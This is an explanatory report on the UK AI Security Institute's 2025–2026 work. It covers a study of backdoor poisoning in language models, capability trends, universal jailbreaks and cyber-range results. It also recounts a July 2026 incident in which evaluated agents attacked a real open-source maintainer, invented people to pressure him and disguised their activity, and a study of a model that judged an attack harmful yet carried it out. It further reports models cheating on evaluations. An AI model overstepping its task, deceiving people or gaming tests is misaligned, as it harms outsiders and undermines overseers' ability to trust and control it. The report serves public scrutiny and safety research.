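Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team came from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The low-stakes backdoor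 made the model write gibberish. It worked at every size with 250 documents, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work at any size with 100.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on about 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. On that assumption, models become safer as they grow, because an attacker would have to plant more text. But if 250 documents are enough, which is 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, larger models don't have that protection.

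The "near-constant" finding rests on tests of three document quantities and four model sizes. The threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents, and frontier models are far larger than any tested. The researchers did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the safety training that developers do before release, and in a separate experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened one. They also did not establish whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. Anthropic added that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into a developer's training data, however few are needed. The study gives less reason for complacency about such attacks, but it did not demonstrate one that works on a released product.

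### Paying for outside research

AISI cannot pursue all such questions with its own staff, and in 2025 it became a substantial funder. In April it announced 20 systemic safety grants for work on protecting the institutions and services that come to depend on AI. It also ran a Challenge Fund for outside research on AI security. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its funding programmes had attracted thousands of proposals.

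The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which AISI announced that summer to fund research on making AI systems act as intended, including the open problems in debate. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that over £27 million was available by 20 February 2026 for about 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) adds that the projects were in eight countries and that AISI planned a second round.

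OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic is another backer. AISI tests both companies' models and already depends on their goodwill for access. Using company money for grants to outside academics is fairly harmless, since it does not pay for the tests themselves, but it gives AISI more to lose if it falls out with a developer. Tom Quinn, writing for Digit, questioned whether spending on safety can keep pace with the industry's growth.

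### The Trends Report

AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. Before the report, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report combined these results to show how the best models had improved. AISI did not name the models it tested or rank their developers.

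| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, "apprentice" level | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | up to 60% above |
| Self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

The cyber figure is the average success rate over repeated attempts, so it is not comparable with the apprentice scores in the joint reports of 2024, which required only one success in ten attempts. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience. Models still did badly on long attacks. AISI reported results for the first three of nine stages in a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing, and success rates on the second and third were low.

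AISI also tracked the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes an expert. For cyber tasks, it had been doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight hours in two years. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth may already have been faster, and in 2026 AISI found that it had sped up.

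Experts scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and the best model scored 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61% (38 × 1.6). AISI's results on troubleshooting experiments confirm that the comparison is relative, because the best models there were almost 90% above experts who scored 44%, and adding the two figures would give more than 100%. In chemistry, where experts scored 48%, models were behind their results in biology but catching up.

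AISI had more direct evidence about laboratory work than in 2024, when it tested only knowledge. People without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol as people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean that about 54% of the model group did, making success about 2.7 times as likely. AISI also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better. Keener novices may both use a model more and work harder, so the link between use and success does not show that the model helped.

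The self-replication score covers 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power, that a model would have to complete before it could copy itself across the internet. Models were good at the early steps of getting money and computing power but poor at setting up a copy and keeping it running. AISI saw no model try any of this unprompted.

AISI relied on outside data to compare open and closed models. Open models trailed the best closed models by about four months on a collection of standard tests and by up to eight months on time horizons. The gap limits how long a closed model's safeguards can help, since an open model may, some months later, do what the closed model refuses to do. AISI later measured the gap itself on cyber tasks and found recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

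### Safeguards

Earlier in 2025, AISI had published principles for evaluating safeguards, under which developers should state what their safeguards must prevent and show evidence that they prevent it. AISI also attacked safeguards, with the developers' cooperation. Beaumont wrote that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse found dozens of vulnerabilities, and AISI's findings helped the companies fix weaknesses.

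In the Trends Report, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Finding one had become much harder in some cases. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

The comparison involves two models in the most heavily defended area, and AISI stressed in the same report that progress was uneven. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably better protected, because the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them. Seven hours is also only one working day for a specialist, though AISI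 expected a novice to need far longer.

Some accounts of the figure left out those qualifications. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", although AISI had not said that the two models came from the same company. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also led with the improvement, and extended the comparison to "multiple model generations". The trade association techUK was more careful, telling members in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that protection varied substantially between developers and kinds of misuse.

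### Results that outsiders cannot check

Ministers presented the report as hard data for a debate that had little evidence. But readers cannot see most of the tasks behind the numbers, or which model earned which score, so they have to trust AISI that the numbers are right. AISI says that details of its high-risk tests could help someone misuse a model. This is a convincing reason to withhold the tasks themselves, because a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains questions that would be useful to someone making one. AISI had also worried earlier that published tests could be gamed.

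Preventing misuse is a less convincing reason for leaving out the names. AISI said it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers, which has little to do with misuse. Naming the most weakly protected model might help attackers find it, but AISI had already named Sonnet when it published that model's safeguard failures in November 2024. Leaving the names out spares companies embarrassment and may help AISI keep its access to models. As in May 2024, it also prevents buyers from telling which models are poorly defended.

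Pooling also makes mistakes harder to catch. The persuasion results can be checked because the full study is public, and the Trends Report does not match it. AISI wrote that larger size makes models less accurate, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate when they trained all the models the same way. AISI also wrote that persuasiveness rises with size among commercial models, where the study found no reliable link. These errors do not change the broad picture, but outsiders could not spot similar ones in the biology or cyber results. Independent reviewers with security clearance could check those results without AISI having to publish any tasks.

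## 2026: rapid cyber gains, an incident in testing and interrupted access

AISI did not name the models in its Trends Report, but it named them in the cyber results it published in 2026. In December 2025 models were still doing badly on long attacks, but by April 2026 one had completed a cyber range from start to finish.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks on its own once it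 had initial access to them, but warned that real networks might be harder targets.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to show that it had improved, because two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had completed that range.

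In May AISI revised its December estimate that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and found that it was doubling faster. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, while one that doubled every four months would grow by a factor of eight.

AISI then needed harder tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path built in for models to find, and its network follows many of the practices that security specialists recommend. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) writes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and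 GPT-6 Astra* that the range was meant to test whether a model could discover a way through such a network by itself.

Two OpenAI models were able to beat the cyber range, according to results AISI published on 1 December. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

| Cyber range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
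| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still solve 12 out of 12 about once in 20 tries, so a perfect score over so few runs does not mean that a model never fails. But the gap between these two models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too wide to be luck.

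Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, so only time and cost do. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of model usage, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models unintended access inside it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warned that the result does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. The lack of defenders may matter most, since a security team would typically have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. The set-up error makes the test poor evidence of whether a model can break in from outside, but it matters less for judging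 what a model can do once inside. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) still called the results a rapid advance since April and said they supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached "Critical", a threshold on the company's own scale of cyber risk.

### Budgets and cheating

AISI found in 2026 that models score higher on cyber tests when they can use more computing power on each attempt. The joint exercise of July 2025 had found almost no such effect in earlier models. A score therefore applies only to the amount of computing power used in the test, and an attacker can buy more computing power for the same money as prices fall.

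AISI also found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, by reaching answers in ways that bypassed the skill being tested. This is a problem for the flag-finding puzzles that AISI has relied on since 2024, because the automatic scorer gives the same mark however the model got the flag. To detect cheating, a person or another model has to read what the agent did. There is also no simple way to correct a published score for both problems, because a tight budget lowers the score and undetected cheating raises it.

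### The July incident

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, says that agents had gone outside the test and had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

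The one-in-five figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. The runs also affected each other, because an agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

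No agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The prompt explains only part of the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

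AISI wrote that it had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The larger failure was that AISI did not monitor the evaluation as it ran, so agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before a general security alert caught them. An outsider who distrusted a piece of code did more to prevent harm than any control in the test.

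At least one other tester had the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed days earlier, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during outside testing. The models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic had paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, according to Forkast. In Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said AISI's incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely.

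AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them.

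### Why Mythos 5 acted as it did

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and wrote that they were part of the simulation. If it had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published on 23 October.

On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so nothing it did reached the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm anyone.

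After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. Also adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues called this "motivated reasoning" because the model seemed to favour whatever conclusion let it continue its task. They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A lack of ability does not explain this pattern, because ordinary mistakes should have supported both conclusions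 and less capable Anthropic models made fewer invalid arguments.

The finding that Mythos 5 said one thing and did another is solid for this scenario, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They could not confirm this without details of Anthropic's training, and they relied on what the model wrote about its reasons, which may not be what drove its behaviour. They warned that such reasoning could make misbehaviour harder for monitoring systems to catch.

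To see whether other models had the same problem, they ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges in which an outsider was a tempting target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models each did so in 1% or less.

AISI had already reported on GPT-6 Astra in September. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding contrasted the model's behaviour in tests with OpenAI's description of it as good at respecting the boundaries of a task. The 32% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought the target was real. However, it still broke the rules of its task, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real person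 while stating that the person was simulated, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers little reassurance.

The low scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles. As with an inability argument, the weakness is that a more capable successor may get past them. The newer Anthropic models usually refused on the grounds that an attack was harmful or out of scope. But they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion.

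### Seventeen days without new models

While AISI was repairing its tests, it lost access to new models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that access returned after 17 days. About halfway through that period, AISI had announced that it was ready to resume most testing.

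According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in the Commons.

The 2024 dispute had raised doubts about whether companies would keep their promises. The 2026 interruption showed that even a company willing to share a model may stop when its own government asks. AISI had no contract or law it could use to oppose the request. The interruption lasted seventeen days, which at the pace of 2026 was long enough for a developer to finish and release a model before AISI's findings could affect it.

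Companies can also give generous access voluntarily. From 10 to 13 November, about a month after regaining access, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy before the model's release, with its cyber safeguards off. A company might well fight a legal demand for this level of access.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham to warn that AI capabilities were outpacing oversight. They published the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the next day at his request. Burnham appeared that day before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and said that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement.

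He proposed four "guardrails" for an international agreement, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

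Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines. He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The third guardrail describes AISI's job and is the one that September's events had put in doubt. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, but none of the measures his office announced that day would require a developer to hand over a model.

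### Influence, and the argument over powers

AISI can plausibly claim to have made some models safer. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic led to fixes in their safeguards, and developers cite its tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But that count comes from the government's own reporting, and outsiders cannot tell how serious the flaws were or whether a company ever delayed a launch because of one.

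Its influence on other governments is easier to see. Several national institutes use Inspect, its testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. That count looks slightly high, since the international network's ten members include the UK itself and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

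The incident also had political effects. According to Forkast, US Representative Ted Lieu said that AISI's disclosure added urgency to his AI Kill Switch Act. In the UK, Burnham's government put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Because the package covers more than AI testing, the funding is only partly a sign of confidence in AISI.

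Many of AISI's critics think it has too little power. According to Westminster Brief, one MP asked ministers whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient. After a separate incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, the government was asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether it was considering new statutory requirements. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and trade committee, wrote on 7 September to press for a meeting with AISI's director and set a deadline of eight days for a reply.

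Legal powers would deal with a reluctant company but would do less about a reluctant White House. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but American developers would then have to choose which government to satisfy, and some might release late in Britain or not at all.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather widen AISI's role so that it depends less on early access. They want it to support Britain's market in AI testing by making Inspect an industry standard and helping to set the requirements that testing firms must meet for the national accreditation service to certify them. They also want it to research ways of verifying what AI developers and agents do. They warn against overstretching its staff and say it should not become a research funder, though it already funds research through the Alignment Project. Their plan would make good use of what AISI has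 built, but testing firms without early access would not replace a government that sees dangerous models before the public does.

Ministers have preferred to leave AISI as it is. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer that October (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, but it does not fit the July 2026 incident, in which a test nearly caused harm using models in a form that customers could not buy.

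AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The practical case for this is that developers give AISI unreleased models with the filters off partly because it cannot fine them for what it finds. A regulator would probably see less and deal with more lawyers. Parliament could avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to share models and giving enforcement to another body. AISI could then keep publishing research, including about its own mistakes, without having to judge who has broken the law.
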